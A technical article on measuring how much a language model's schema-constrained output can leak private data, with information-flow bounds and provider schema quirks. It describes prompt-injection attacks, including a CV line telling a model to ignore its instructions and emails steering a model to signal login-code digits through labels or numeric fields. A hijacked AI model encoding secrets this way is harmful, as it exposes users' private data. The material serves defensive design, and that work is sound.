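# How much an observer can learn from a language model's constrained output: information-flow bounds and measured leakage

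## The setting: a model reads private data and may answer only in a fixed form

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much someone can learn about a secret from the output of a system that handles it. The field has a new use now that language models read mail, files and databases on people's behalf, often for a program that needs only a short answer in a fixed form. For example, a model might read a person's mailbox and report which kind of message most needs attention. One message contains a six-digit login code from a bank. The model may return only one of six labels (billing, travel, work, family, security, other). Because there are a million possible codes and only six possible answers, one answer can reveal only a limited amount about the code.

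The code is the secret. The observer is anyone who tries to infer the code from the label. This could be an employee of the company that runs the service, or an outsider who sees only what the label triggers, such as an automatic reply. A hostile observer is also called an adversary. The observer can't see the mailbox or any notes the model writes before answering.

How much the label reveals depends on what the observer controls. An observer with no control learns almost nothing about the digits, because a model that answers correctly returns "security" whether the code is 104772 or 958310. An observer who writes the question can ask for "billing" if the first digit is 0 or 1, "travel" if it is 2 or 3, and so on, so the label narrows the first digit to two values. An observer who can't change the question can still email the same request to the mailbox, but this works only if the model follows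 it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) assumes roughly this last sort of adversary. The paper studies agents, programs in which a model can call tools such as a web search or an email client. In its threat model, the user's messages and the agent's configuration are trusted and public. The adversary cannot read the model's queries and responses directly, but can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and watch the effects of some tool calls.

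### Tokens, schemas and constrained decoding

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Without constraints on the output, this procedure can produce any text.

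An output schema is a machine-checkable description of the permitted answers. For the mailbox, it describes an object with a single field, whose value must come from a list of six strings (an enumeration). OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model writes. Before generation starts, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. After every token, the inference engine (the program that runs the model) uses the grammar and the text so far to determine which tokens may come next, and masks the rest. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) explains that masking sets the scores of invalid tokens to minus infinity before sampling, so that softmax gives them a probability of zero. If the vocabulary splits "travel" into "tra"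 and "vel", then once the model has produced "tra", the mask allows only continuations that complete "travel".

Applying a mask differs in kind from asking the model to keep to the format, or training it to. OpenAI first trained a new model, which matched complicated schemas 93% of the time on the company's own benchmark, and adding the mask raised this to 100%. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference using the support set, the tokens that the mask admits at a given step. Prompting and training shift probability among tokens but leave all of them possible, whereas a mask removes some. The paper's guarantees therefore concern "what the decoder can emit, not what the model prefers". How many tokens a mask removes depends on the grammar. In one of the paper's examples, a small model had to name a variable in a program. A grammar that accepted any identifier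 admitted 32,451 tokens at the first step, while a tighter one admitted only the names that the program had already declared.

The engine must be exact to guarantee that every completed string belongs to the set the grammar describes. Even then, the string may not be a sensible answer.

### Prompt injection, and why the mask survives it

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in data the model reads, and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. David C says this works because models predict the next token from all the text they are given, and nothing in that process separates instructions from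 data. He thinks the weakness may never be fully fixed, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model.

Tests so far support him, though the best models have become much harder to hijack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants saw the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for, so these rates overstate what an attacker without that information would achieve. But even at 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who sends 200 emails would succeed once on average.

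A later model, Claude Opus 5, did better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic counted no successful attacks on it in 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that also covers older and smaller models, found that an average of 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised when judged by a language model, and 15.4% when judged by a mechanical check. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) shows that the attacker's effort matters. A ready-made attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, while an attack that adapted to the defender's replies succeeded in 6 of 80 within 25 queries. The percentages from these tests can't be compared directly because the models,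 attackers and judges differ. None of the tests shows that injection will always fail, so a guarantee about leakage has to cover the case where it succeeds.

The mask still limits the output when a planted email hijacks the model, because the mask is computed outside the model. The email is part of the model's input and can change the scores in any way, even making "travel" certain. But the engine computes the mask only from the grammar and the tokens already written. A hijacked model can therefore choose among the six labels for the attacker's purposes, and can use the choice to signal a digit of the code, but it cannot return a seventh label. A bound that counts the permitted answers still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the model picks one.

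This setting assumes that the attacker cannot change the schema, so an observer who may write the question must not also write the list of answers. The list should not come from the private data either. Zhang and colleagues build their grammars during generation from the names the program contains at that point, which suits code. If a mail service did the same and offered the names of people in the mailbox as labels, the list itself would reveal who had written.

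Output from commercial systems does not always match the schema either. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, and an answer cut off at its length limit may not match it. The capitalisation of labels is not guaranteed, so "Conversation topic 3" can come back as "Conversation Topic 3". The interface does not enforce limits on string length. Anthropic's software libraries remove such a limit from the schema and add it to the field's description as a request, and some of them check the answer afterwards. In OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a refusal arrives as free text in a separate field, and a content filter can cut an answer short.

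The layout also leaks smaller amounts of information. According to OpenAI, an answer may open with a brace alone or with a brace and a line break, and an observer who sees the raw text can tell these apart. OpenAI also suggests adding a separate field for the model's reasoning to improve the answer. An observer who could read that field would see free-form text, so the six labels would no longer limit what they could learn.

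A short piece of ordinary code between the model and the observer can close most of these gaps. It ignores capitalisation and layout, passes on only the label, and replaces any other answer with one fixed error message. The observer then sees one of seven outputs, either one of the six labels or the error. The error can also reveal information, because a planted email might be written to make the model refuse when the code starts with a 9.

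### Two directions of flow

A secret can leak out through the model's answer, and untrusted text can influence whatever acts on that answer. Security engineers call protection against leaks confidentiality and protection against untrusted influence integrity. Costa and colleagues give every piece of data an agent handles a label for each, and a fixed policy allows or blocks each action based on those labels.

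The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues included an email attack that did damage only through the inward flow. A user asked an assistant to check for urgent email. A fake marketing message in the inbox contained instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack worked, the user got a harmless-looking summary and missed the deadline, but the attacker learned nothing.

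The two flows often combine. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails on a project, and a malicious email tells the agent to send the top message in the mailbox to an outside address. The untrusted text steers the agent, and the secret leaves through the agent's action. A fixed list of answers limits both flows, so their design gives such material to a quarantined model that has no tools and must answer under a schema. The limit gives less protection against the inward flow. If the label "security" makes a program lock the user's bank account, one planted email can get the account locked, even though the attacker had only six labels to choose from.

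### Channel, prior and output set

Three terms define the setting precisely enough for calculation. The output set Y contains every distinct output the observer could see, and |Y| is its size. The channel is a table giving the probability C(x,y) that secret x produces output y. It uses probabilities because the software draws tokens at random, so the same mailbox can yield different labels on different runs. The prior is the probability the observer assigns to each possible secret before seeing any output.

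A cut-down mailbox shows how these fit together. Let the secret be only whether the code begins with a low digit or a high one, let the model return only "security" or "other", and suppose that it behaves erratically, with these invented numbers:

| Secret | "security" | "other" |
|---|---|---|
| Code begins with 0–4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Code begins with 5–9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1, since the model must return something. If the observer's prior gives each half of the range a probability of 0.5, then the code is low and the model returns "security" 45% of the time, and the code is high and the model returns "security" 10% of the time. An observer who sees "security" can therefore raise the probability of a low code from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. An observer who already had a hint about the code would start from a different prior and end with a different probability. The table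 would be the same for both, because the channel doesn't depend on the observer's prior.

An attacker could plant an email instructing the model to return "security" for a low first digit and "other" for a high one. If the model follows the instruction, the first row becomes 1 and 0, the second becomes 0 and 1, and the label reveals whether the digit is low or high. Prompt injection thus lets the attacker change the numbers in the table, but not add columns, because the schema fixes those. For the full mailbox, the table has a million rows, one per code, and six columns, or seven with the error message. If the bank draws its codes uniformly, each code has a prior of one in a million.

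### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to a service program and wants none of it to reach the program's owner. The owner must at least receive a bill, and the service can encode the data in it. Lampson wrote that restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer. Reducing it to zero takes far more drastic measures. He also described covert channels, which are not intended for communication, such as the load that the service puts on a shared computer. He thought these could be blocked, for instance by slowing the program down, but that this might take substantial resources. If the customer could accept some leakage, a less demanding alternative was to bound the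 channels' capacity. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) gives similar advice for AI agents, which is to reduce a covert channel's capacity as far as the system's usefulness permits when the channel cannot be removed. In the mailbox example, the label corresponds to the bill. The model's response time is closer to the load on the computer. It is a side channel, meaning something observable besides the declared output, and the schema does not limit it.

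## Why the number of possible answers limits the leak

Proving that six labels can reveal only a limited amount about a login code requires a measure of how exposed the code is. Researchers have proposed several measures, and the shortest proof uses the observer's chance of guessing the code.

### Vulnerability before and after the output

Vulnerability is the probability that the observer guesses the secret correctly in one try. An observer who has seen no output does best to guess the most probable secret, so the vulnerability V(X) is the largest probability in the prior. For a code that the bank draws uniformly, V(X) is one in a million. If people chose their own codes and one person in twenty chose 123456, it would be at least 0.05.

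Many services allow several tries, and V(X) limits those too. The probability that m tries succeed is at most m times V(X), because each try names one secret and no secret has a probability above V(X). Three tries at a random six-digit code succeed with probability at most three in a million.

After seeing an output, the observer revises the probabilities and guesses the secret that is now most probable. The vulnerability after the output, written V(X|Y), is the chance that this guess is right, averaged over all possible outputs. If π(x) is the prior probability of secret x, then the probability that the secret is x and the output is y is π(x)·C(x,y). For each output, the observer picks the secret that makes this product largest, so V(X|Y) is the sum of these largest products over all outputs.

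The simplified mailbox with two outputs shows the calculation. The code's first digit is equally likely to be low or high, so the observer starts with a 0.5 chance of guessing the correct half of the range. On seeing "security", the observer guesses low, which contributes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to the overall chance of guessing correctly after the output. On seeing "other", the observer guesses high, which contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The total, called the vulnerability after the output, is 0.85, or 1.7 times the starting value.

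Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of that factor, here about 0.77 bit. It equals the min-entropy before the output, log2(1/V(X)), minus the min-entropy after it. With one bit of leakage the observer's chance doubles, and with two bits it quadruples. The leakage is never negative, since an observer can always ignore the output. Geoffrey Smith proposed this measure in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), and Aarhus University's course slides *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce the central pages of his paper.

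### The proof

The bound takes three lines, in which Σ_y means a sum over all outputs and max_x means the largest value over all secrets:

```
V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x π(x)·C(x,y)
       ≤ Σ_y max_x π(x)
       = |Y| · V(X)
```

The top line restates the definition. The inequality holds because C(x,y) is a probability, so replacing it with 1 cannot make any product smaller. After that replacement, nothing inside the sum depends on y, so the sum equals |Y| · V(X). Dividing by V(X) and taking logarithms gives a min-entropy leakage of at most log2 |Y|.

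The same bound can be shown without algebra. An observer who can't see the label could pick one of the six labels at random and make the guess they would have made on seeing it. The pick matches the real label one time in six, so this observer succeeds at least a sixth as often as one who sees the label. No observer can succeed with probability greater than V(X) without seeing the label, so seeing it multiplies the chance of success by at most six.

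The proof assumes only that the table's entries are probabilities, so it holds whether or not the model has been hijacked. It also holds against an observer who has a copy of the model and unlimited computing power, because V(X|Y) is already calculated for the best possible guess.

This limit depends on counting every output the observer can distinguish. If there are six possible answers and the observer can also tell a fast response from a slow one, there are twelve outputs. The prior must also account for everything the observer already knew, including what earlier answers revealed.

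The observer's prior may be wrong. Hamadou, Sassone and Palamidessi point out in *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* that an attacker may be relying on outdated data or deliberate lies. An attacker misled by a false tip could start with almost no chance of guessing the secret and recover once the output shows that the tip was false, so their chance might rise by more than a factor of |Y|. The final chance still cannot exceed |Y| times V(X), provided that V(X) is calculated from the probabilities with which secrets actually arise, because acting on a false belief never gives a better chance than acting on the true probabilities.

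The number of possible secrets also limits the leak. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) shows that a secret with two possible values cannot leak more than one bit, however long the answer is. It also proves that later processing cannot increase the leak. If a mail service sends an automatic reply that depends on the mailbox only through the label, an outsider who reads the reply learns no more about the code than they would from the label itself.

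### The exact worst case for a known channel

Replacing every entry of the table with 1 is wasteful when the model is noisy. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, keep the entries and replace only the prior. For each output, the largest product π(x)·C(x,y) cannot exceed V(X) times the largest entry in that output's column. Adding up the columns shows that the output multiplies vulnerability by at most the sum of the column maxima. A uniform prior reaches this limit exactly, since every π(x) then equals V(X). The largest min-entropy leakage over all priors, called min-capacity, is therefore

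```
min-capacity = log2 Σ_y max_x C(x,y)
```

In the cut-down mailbox example, the column maxima are 0.9 and 0.8. Their sum is 1.7, which matches the earlier factor because the prior was uniform.

Min-capacity reaches log2 |Y| exactly when every column contains a 1, meaning that each output has some secret that always produces it. A deterministic channel, in which each secret has one fixed output, meets this condition for all the outputs it can produce, but a channel can also meet it without being deterministic. In the full mailbox, six codes are enough if each always produces a different label. The model could answer at random for the other 999,994 codes and the min-capacity would still be log2 6, or about 2.58 bits. An honest model that returns "security" for every code has one column of ones and five columns of zeros, so its column maxima add up to 1 and its min-capacity is zero.

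A random choice inside the channel can make min-capacity much lower than the bound from counting outputs. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues consider a system that holds random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, picks a user at random, and reveals that user's number and password. There are 1,024,000 possible outputs, so counting gives about 20 bits. If user 17 has a given password, the system reveals that pair with probability only 1/1,000. The same is true for every user, so every column maximum is 1/1,000, the maxima add up to 1,024, and min-capacity is 10 bits. The other 10 bits only identify the user, whom the system chose independently of the passwords.

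The exact formula requires the table, which nobody knows for a language model. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed to estimate the worst-case leakage from samples grows as the rarest secret becomes rarer. With six outputs and a million equally likely codes, their lower bound is roughly three million runs, up to a constant factor they don't specify. An attacker who planted an email after the measurement would also change the table. The bound log2 |Y| may be loose, but it needs no measurements and still holds under this attack.

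### Why Smith rejected Shannon entropy

When Smith wrote, most researchers measured leakage with Shannon entropy, H(X), which is the average of log2(1/π(x)) over the secrets. A uniformly random 32-bit number has 32 bits of entropy. Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the entropy of the secret minus the average entropy that remains once the output is known. Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information over all priors. For a deterministic program, mutual information equals the entropy of the output, so a program that copies the last five bits of a uniformly random 32-bit secret leaks 5 bits and leaves 27 bits unknown.

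Smith accepted that mutual information correctly identifies when a deterministic program leaks nothing, since it is zero exactly when the program's output does not depend on the secret. He objected to using it to measure nonzero leakage because he wanted a measure that bounds the observer's chance of guessing the secret, and he found that mutual information does not.

Smith looked at two known theorems that might have supplied a guarantee. Massey's theorem gives a minimum for the average number of guesses an observer needs. With 27 bits remaining, that minimum is about 34 million, reasonably close to the true average of about 67 million. But a secret that takes millions of guesses on average can still have a good chance of being guessed on the first try. Fano's inequality gives a minimum for the probability that a single guess is wrong. For the same program, that minimum is 0.8125, while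 the true probability is 0.9999999925. No one could tighten the inequality much in general, because he had an example in which it was almost exact.

That example is one of a pair of programs. Both read a uniformly random secret of 8k bits. One prints the secret if it is a multiple of 8 and prints 1 otherwise. The other always prints the last k+1 bits. Lecture slides from the University of Minnesota (2019) work out the 32-bit case, where k is 4:

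| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the secret if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise prints 1 | 4.169 bits | about 1 in 8 | about 29 bits |
| Prints the last five bits | 5 bits | 1 in 134,217,728 | 5 bits |

The program that prints the last five bits is slightly worse by mutual information, yet it leaves the observer almost no chance of guessing the whole secret. The other program reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The contrast grows for longer secrets. The mutual information is about k+0.169 bits for the program that prints multiples of 8 and k+1 bits for the program that prints the last bits, but the chance of a correct guess stays near 1/8 for the first and falls to 1 in 2^(7k−1) for the second.

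Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, explains the disagreement by saying that Shannon entropy measures the average case and min-entropy the worst case. That is roughly right, but V(X|Y) is also an average over outputs. The Shannon measure averages the bits gained, while vulnerability averages the observer's chance of guessing the secret. The program prints a multiple of 8 an eighth of the time, and the observer then gains all 32 bits. When it prints 1, the observer rules out only an eighth of the values and gains 0.19 bit. The average gain is 4 + 0.169 bits, which doesn't show that one run in eight reveals the whole secret. In those runs the chance of guessing correctly is 1, so they contribute 1/8 to the vulnerability.

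Smith's measure also has a limitation, which he illustrated with a third program that prints all but the last three bits of the secret. For a 32-bit secret, its min-entropy leakage is about 29 bits, almost the same as that of the program that prints multiples of 8. Its observer never learns the whole secret but always narrows it to eight values. If a login page allowed eight tries, the observer would always get in using the third program's output, but only about one time in eight using the output of the program that prints multiples of 8. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the choice between Shannon entropy and min-entropy as a long-standing debate. The choice matters less for a bound based on counting outputs, because log2 |Y| limits both kinds of leakage.

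### Shannon capacity never exceeds min-capacity

The figure of 4.169 bits depends on the uniform prior. If the secret is instead equally likely to be any multiple of 8 or one other number, included so that the output 1 can also occur, the program reveals the secret completely and the mutual information is about 29 bits. Shannon capacity is the largest mutual information over all priors, so it would have shown that the program could leak this much. As Alvim and colleagues note, Shannon capacity and min-capacity are always equal for deterministic channels.

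A language model that samples its tokens is not deterministic, and the Shannon capacity and min-capacity of a noisy channel can differ. Braun and colleagues give a pair of channels with three secrets and three outputs. In both, each secret produces its own output with probability 2/3. One channel splits the remaining probability equally between the other two outputs, and the other channel gives it all to one of them. The Shannon capacities are 1/3 bit and 2/3 bit, respectively. But with equally likely secrets, both channels raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/3 to 2/3, so both have a min-capacity of 1 bit.

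Shannon capacity errs in only one direction. Write p(y) for the overall probability of output y, and M(y) for the largest entry in its column. Then, for any prior:

```
I(X;Y) = Σ_y Σ_x π(x)·C(x,y)·log2( C(x,y) / p(y) )
       ≤ Σ_y p(y)·log2( M(y) / p(y) )
       ≤ log2 Σ_y M(y)
```

The first inequality replaces C(x,y) inside the logarithm with the column maximum M(y). Summing π(x)·C(x,y) over x then gives p(y). The second inequality holds because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The last expression is min-capacity. It does not depend on the prior, so it bounds the mutual information for every prior and hence the Shannon capacity. Since M(y) is at most 1, min-capacity is at most log2 |Y|.

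A yes/no answer shows most clearly how far apart these numbers can be. Suppose code outside the model flips the model's true answer with probability 0.4. Each column of the table then has a maximum of 0.6. The maxima add up to 1.2, so min-capacity is log2 1.2, or about 0.26 bit. Shannon capacity is 1 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, or about 0.03 bit. Counting the two possible answers gives 1 bit.

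An observer who starts with even odds ends with a 60% chance of being right. Treating the Shannon figure as a limit on guessing would put that chance at no more than 51%. The ratio of min-capacity to Shannon capacity grows with the noise. It is about 100 at a flip probability of 0.49, and Issa and colleagues show that it has no upper limit. They explain that Shannon capacity measures how much a receiver can reconstruct with a small probability of error. Someone guessing a secret doesn't need that reliability, because any improvement in the odds helps.

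The 0.26-bit limit is guaranteed only because the flip happens outside the model. If the designer instead asked the model to give a false answer 40% of the time, an attacker could plant an email telling it to stop, and the limit would return to 1 bit.

### Observers who want something other than the whole secret

Many observers don't need to guess the exact secret in one try. They may only need the first few digits of a code or a value close to a salary, or they may have several tries. Quantitative information flow describes these aims with a gain function g(w,x), which gives the value of guessing w when the secret is x. The observer's best expected gain replaces vulnerability, and is written V_g(X) before the output and V_g(X|Y) after it. The g-leakage is the base-2 logarithm of V_g(X|Y)/V_g(X). If the gain is 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else, g-leakage equals min-entropy leakage.

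A gain function can distinguish the two programs that Smith's measure could not. Suppose the observer names eight values and gains 1 if the 32-bit secret is among them. Before any output, the expected gain is 1 in 2^29. The program that hides the last three bits raises the expected gain to 1, a leakage of 29 bits. The program that prints the secret only when it is a multiple of 8 raises it to about 1/8, a leakage of 26 bits.

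It might seem that a designer would have to guess the attacker's gain function before promising anything. A result known as the Miracle Theorem, which Alvim and colleagues restate from earlier work, removes that worry. For every prior and every non-negative gain function, g-leakage is at most the min-capacity. The proof follows the same pattern as the earlier ones:

```
V_g(X|Y) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π(x)·C(x,y)·g(w,x)
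         ≤ Σ_y M(y) · max_w Σ_x π(x)·g(w,x)
         = ( Σ_y M(y) ) · V_g(X)
```

If no gain is negative, replacing C(x,y) with the column maximum M(y) cannot decrease the sum. With negative gains, the inequality can fail, and the ratio may be meaningless because V_g(X) can be zero or less. The theorem as stated therefore does not apply to an attacker who is penalized for a wrong guess, a case covered in a later section.

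In the mailbox example, suppose the observer wants only the first three digits of the code. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and seeing which of the six labels the model outputs raises that chance to at most six in a thousand.

The theorem's bound also covers cases where an output is informative but the min-entropy leakage is zero. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a test that detects cancer in 90% of patients who have it and wrongly reports it in 7% of those who do not. One person in 125 has the disease. The min-entropy leakage of the test result is zero because "no cancer" remains the best guess even after a positive result. Yet a positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, which an insurer might well want to know. The column maxima of this channel, 0.90 and 0.93, add up to 1.83, so its min-capacity is about 0.87 bit. The leakage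 equals this min-capacity under a gain function that rewards a correct guess in inverse proportion to the secret's probability. Alvim and colleagues prove that this kind of gain function reaches min-capacity for every prior that gives each secret some probability, so no smaller bound could hold for all attackers.

All these bounds limit a ratio, which can be a poor guide to harm. The system that reveals one random user's password multiplies the chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords by 1,024, from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990, but both chances are negligible. It also multiplies the chance of guessing some user's password by 1,024, from about one in a thousand to certainty. The leakage is 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues suggest, as a rough rule, that a leak is significant only if the ratio and the difference between the chances before and after the leak are both large.

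### Guesses about anything connected with the secret

A gain function still scores guesses against the data that the model reads, but the observer may care about something that can only be inferred from that data. For example, the messages in a mailbox might make it more or less likely that its owner is about to change jobs, even if none of them mentions it. Issa and colleagues cover this case by letting U be any discrete quantity linked to the output only through the secret X, including quantities that depend partly on chance. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output can raise the chance of guessing U correctly, over every choice of U.

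Although there are infinitely many choices of U, the answer is the familiar sum of column maxima, taken over secrets with non-zero probability. Maximal leakage therefore equals min-capacity when every secret is possible, and can be smaller when the prior rules some out. Replacing C(x,y) with M(y), as before, shows that no U can exceed this limit. To show that some U reaches it, Issa and colleagues split each secret into pieces. If one secret is three times as probable as the rarest, they divide it into three equally likely pieces and ask the observer to guess the piece. When the probabilities divide evenly, all the pieces are equally likely, which recreates the uniform prior where leakage is greatest. They also cover probabilities that do not divide evenly.

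The limit stays the same even if the observer chooses what to guess only after seeing the output, makes several guesses, or needs only to come close. This matters for mail and files, where a designer can't list in advance everything someone might want to find out. If the observer had a 10% chance of correctly guessing that the owner is changing jobs, a yes/no answer can raise that chance to at most 20%, whatever the question was.

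Issa and colleagues also derive a limit on the difference between an observer's chances of guessing the secret before and after seeing the output. If the maximal leakage is ℓ bits, the difference is at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ). For a yes/no answer the limit is one half, which is the gain for an observer who starts with even odds and learns the truth. For six labels it is five sixths. These limits are large, so a small output set protects a secret well only if the secret was already hard to guess.

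### Six labels and a six-digit code

Seeing which of six possible labels a model outputs can raise an observer's chance of guessing a random six-digit login code from one in a million to at most six in a million, a leakage of at most about 2.58 bits.

An attacker who hijacks the model can reach the limit with any rule that assigns each code a fixed label and uses all six labels. One such rule divides the codes into six groups of roughly equal size, so each label leaves about 167,000 candidates and one guess among them succeeds about six times in a million. Another rule reserves five labels for five particular codes and returns "other" for the remaining 999,995. The observer then learns the code for certain five times in a million and otherwise learns almost nothing, but the average chance of guessing correctly is again six in a million. The earlier rule that pairs up first digits uses only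 five labels, so it gives a chance of five in a million.

Counting the fixed error message as a seventh output raises the limit to seven in a million. If the bank allows three tries, an observer who sees one of the six labels has at most an 18 in a million chance of guessing the code, compared with three in a million without a label.

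## Turning a schema, a character limit or a token budget into bits

The limit of log2 |Y| bits is useful only if the count |Y| is correct. A list of six labels is easy to count, but most schemas have several fields of different kinds, so the table gives a counting rule for each kind. N is the number of values one item can take, A is the number of characters in the alphabet, and V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

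| Construct | Number of outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 2 | 1 bit |
| Enumeration of k labels | k | Six labels: 2.58 bits |
| Integer from a to b | b − a + 1 | 1 to 5: 2.32 bits |
| Optional field | N + 1 | Six labels or nothing: 7 outputs, 2.81 bits |
| Array of at most m items | 1 + N + N² + … + N^m | Up to three labels from the six, repeats allowed: 259 outputs, 8.02 bits |
| String of at most n characters | 1 + A + A² + … + A^n | Up to four digits: 11,111 outputs, 13.4 bits |
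| At most n tokens | at most 1 + V + V² + … + V^n | One token from 200,000: 17.6 bits |

The 1 at the start of each sum counts the empty array or string. The token rule gives only an upper limit on the number of distinct texts, because different token sequences can spell the same text, as "tra" followed by "vel" and the single token "travel" do. An observer who watches the text arrive piece by piece may be able to tell such sequences apart, so the larger count is safer to use.

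When an object has several fields and allows every combination of their values, the number of possible objects is the product of the number of values each field can take. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the bits for each field add up to the object's total. If some combinations are impossible, the product is still an upper limit.

The length of a schema is therefore a poor measure of its capacity. OpenAI allows at most 1,000 enumeration values in one schema. A single field with 1,000 labels carries about 10 bits, while 500 fields with two labels each also reach the limit but carry 500 bits.

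### A schema with 60 outputs

Suppose the mail service returns three fields for the message that most needs attention: whether it needs a reply today, one of the six labels, and a priority from 1 to 5. The schema allows 2 × 6 × 5 = 60 outputs, or 5.9 bits. By the bound proved earlier, an observer who sees one answer can guess a random six-digit login code with probability at most 60 in a million.

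Suppose the developer adds a note of up to 40 characters so that the model can explain its choice. Printable ASCII has 95 characters (English letters, digits, punctuation and the space), so each character in the note carries up to 6.57 bits.

```
three fields     2 × 6 × 5 = 60                    5.9 bits
note             1 + 95 + 95² + … + 95^40        262.8 bits
whole object     60 × (1 + 95 + … + 95^40)       268.7 bits

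20 free tokens   200,000^20                      352.2 bits
```

The note accounts for almost 98% of the total. Allowing strings shorter than 40 characters adds only about 0.02 bit. The alphabet matters much more. A 40-character note could carry about 803 bits if it could use any of the roughly 1.1 million characters that Unicode has room for.

The last line of the calculation is for an answer with no schema, limited to 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000. At 17.6 bits per token, it could carry about 352 bits. If a developer sets both a character limit and a token limit, the smaller bit count applies.

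Many ordinary schemas have no such limits. The first example in Anthropic's documentation extracts a person's name, email address, preferred plan and whether they asked for a demonstration. The last field is a Boolean, but the other three are strings of any length. The sample request stops the model after 1,024 tokens, which would allow about 18,000 bits with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

### Why a bound on free text rarely reassures

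The bound multiplies the observer's starting chance by the number of outputs, and a probability can't exceed 1. Once there are as many outputs as possible secrets, the bound no longer rules anything out. For the login code, a very short note is enough to reach that point:

| Longest note allowed | Number of outputs | Limit on the chance of guessing the code |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 60 | 0.006% |
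| 1 character | 5,760 | 0.6% |
| 2 characters | 547,260 | 55% |
| 3 characters | about 52 million | 100% |

A 256-bit encryption key fits into a note of 39 printable characters. A calendar date can carry a six-digit code, which needs 19.9 bits, because the years 0000 to 9999 contain about 3.65 million dates, or 21.8 bits. A developer who needs only dates within the coming year can cut the date's capacity to 8.5 bits by rejecting all others.

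The bound is still useful for very large secrets, since 269 bits cannot reproduce a whole mailbox. But an attacker usually wants only a small part of it, such as a password or an account number.

An honest model would use only a tiny fraction of the possible notes, since most are gibberish. The bound has to count all of them because a hijacked model could use any of them as a code word. Measurements of how much models reveal in free text, covered later, are sometimes much smaller, but they hold only for the attacks the experimenters tried.

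### Limits that a provider does not enforce

The count of 60 assumes that the software enforces every limit in the schema. The documentation of the two largest providers of structured output shows several differences:

| Possible source of extra outputs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and cut-off answers | May not match the schema | May not match the schema |
| Order of keys | Fixed, with required fields first | Fixed, as in the schema |
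| Range of a number | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Maximum length of an array | Not supported | Supported, except in fine-tuned models |
| Length of a string | No length setting, but simple patterns can limit it | Patterns can limit it, except in fine-tuned models |
| Capitalisation of labels | May differ from the schema | Promises a valid label |

The missing number range matters most for the example schema. Most of Anthropic's software libraries turn a range of 1 to 5 into a request in the field's description, as they do with a limit on string length. A hijacked model could then return 958310 as the priority and reveal the whole login code, and at least one helper in the TypeScript library would not check the answer afterwards. Listing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as an enumeration avoids the problem, because Anthropic's interface accepts numbers as enumeration values.

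OpenAI's range limits can let a secret through too. One of its examples asks for a temperature between −130 and 130 but declares it as a number, which may have decimal places. The value 71.958310 is within the range and contains the login code. OpenAI also lets developers require a multiple of some value. Requiring multiples of 0.1 leaves 2,601 possible temperatures, or 11.3 bits.

OpenAI's example pattern for a username requires an @ sign followed by one or more letters, digits or underscores. This allows 63 possibilities for each character after the @ sign but sets no maximum length. With a limit of 15 characters after the @ sign, the field could carry up to about 90 bits.

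Google Cloud's *Structured output* says that to ensure valid JSON every time, a request must include both a schema and a setting that selects JSON, the text format in which these services return objects. Google Cloud's list of supported formats also includes one for a bare label, which has no braces, keys or spacing to vary.

### Errors as extra outputs

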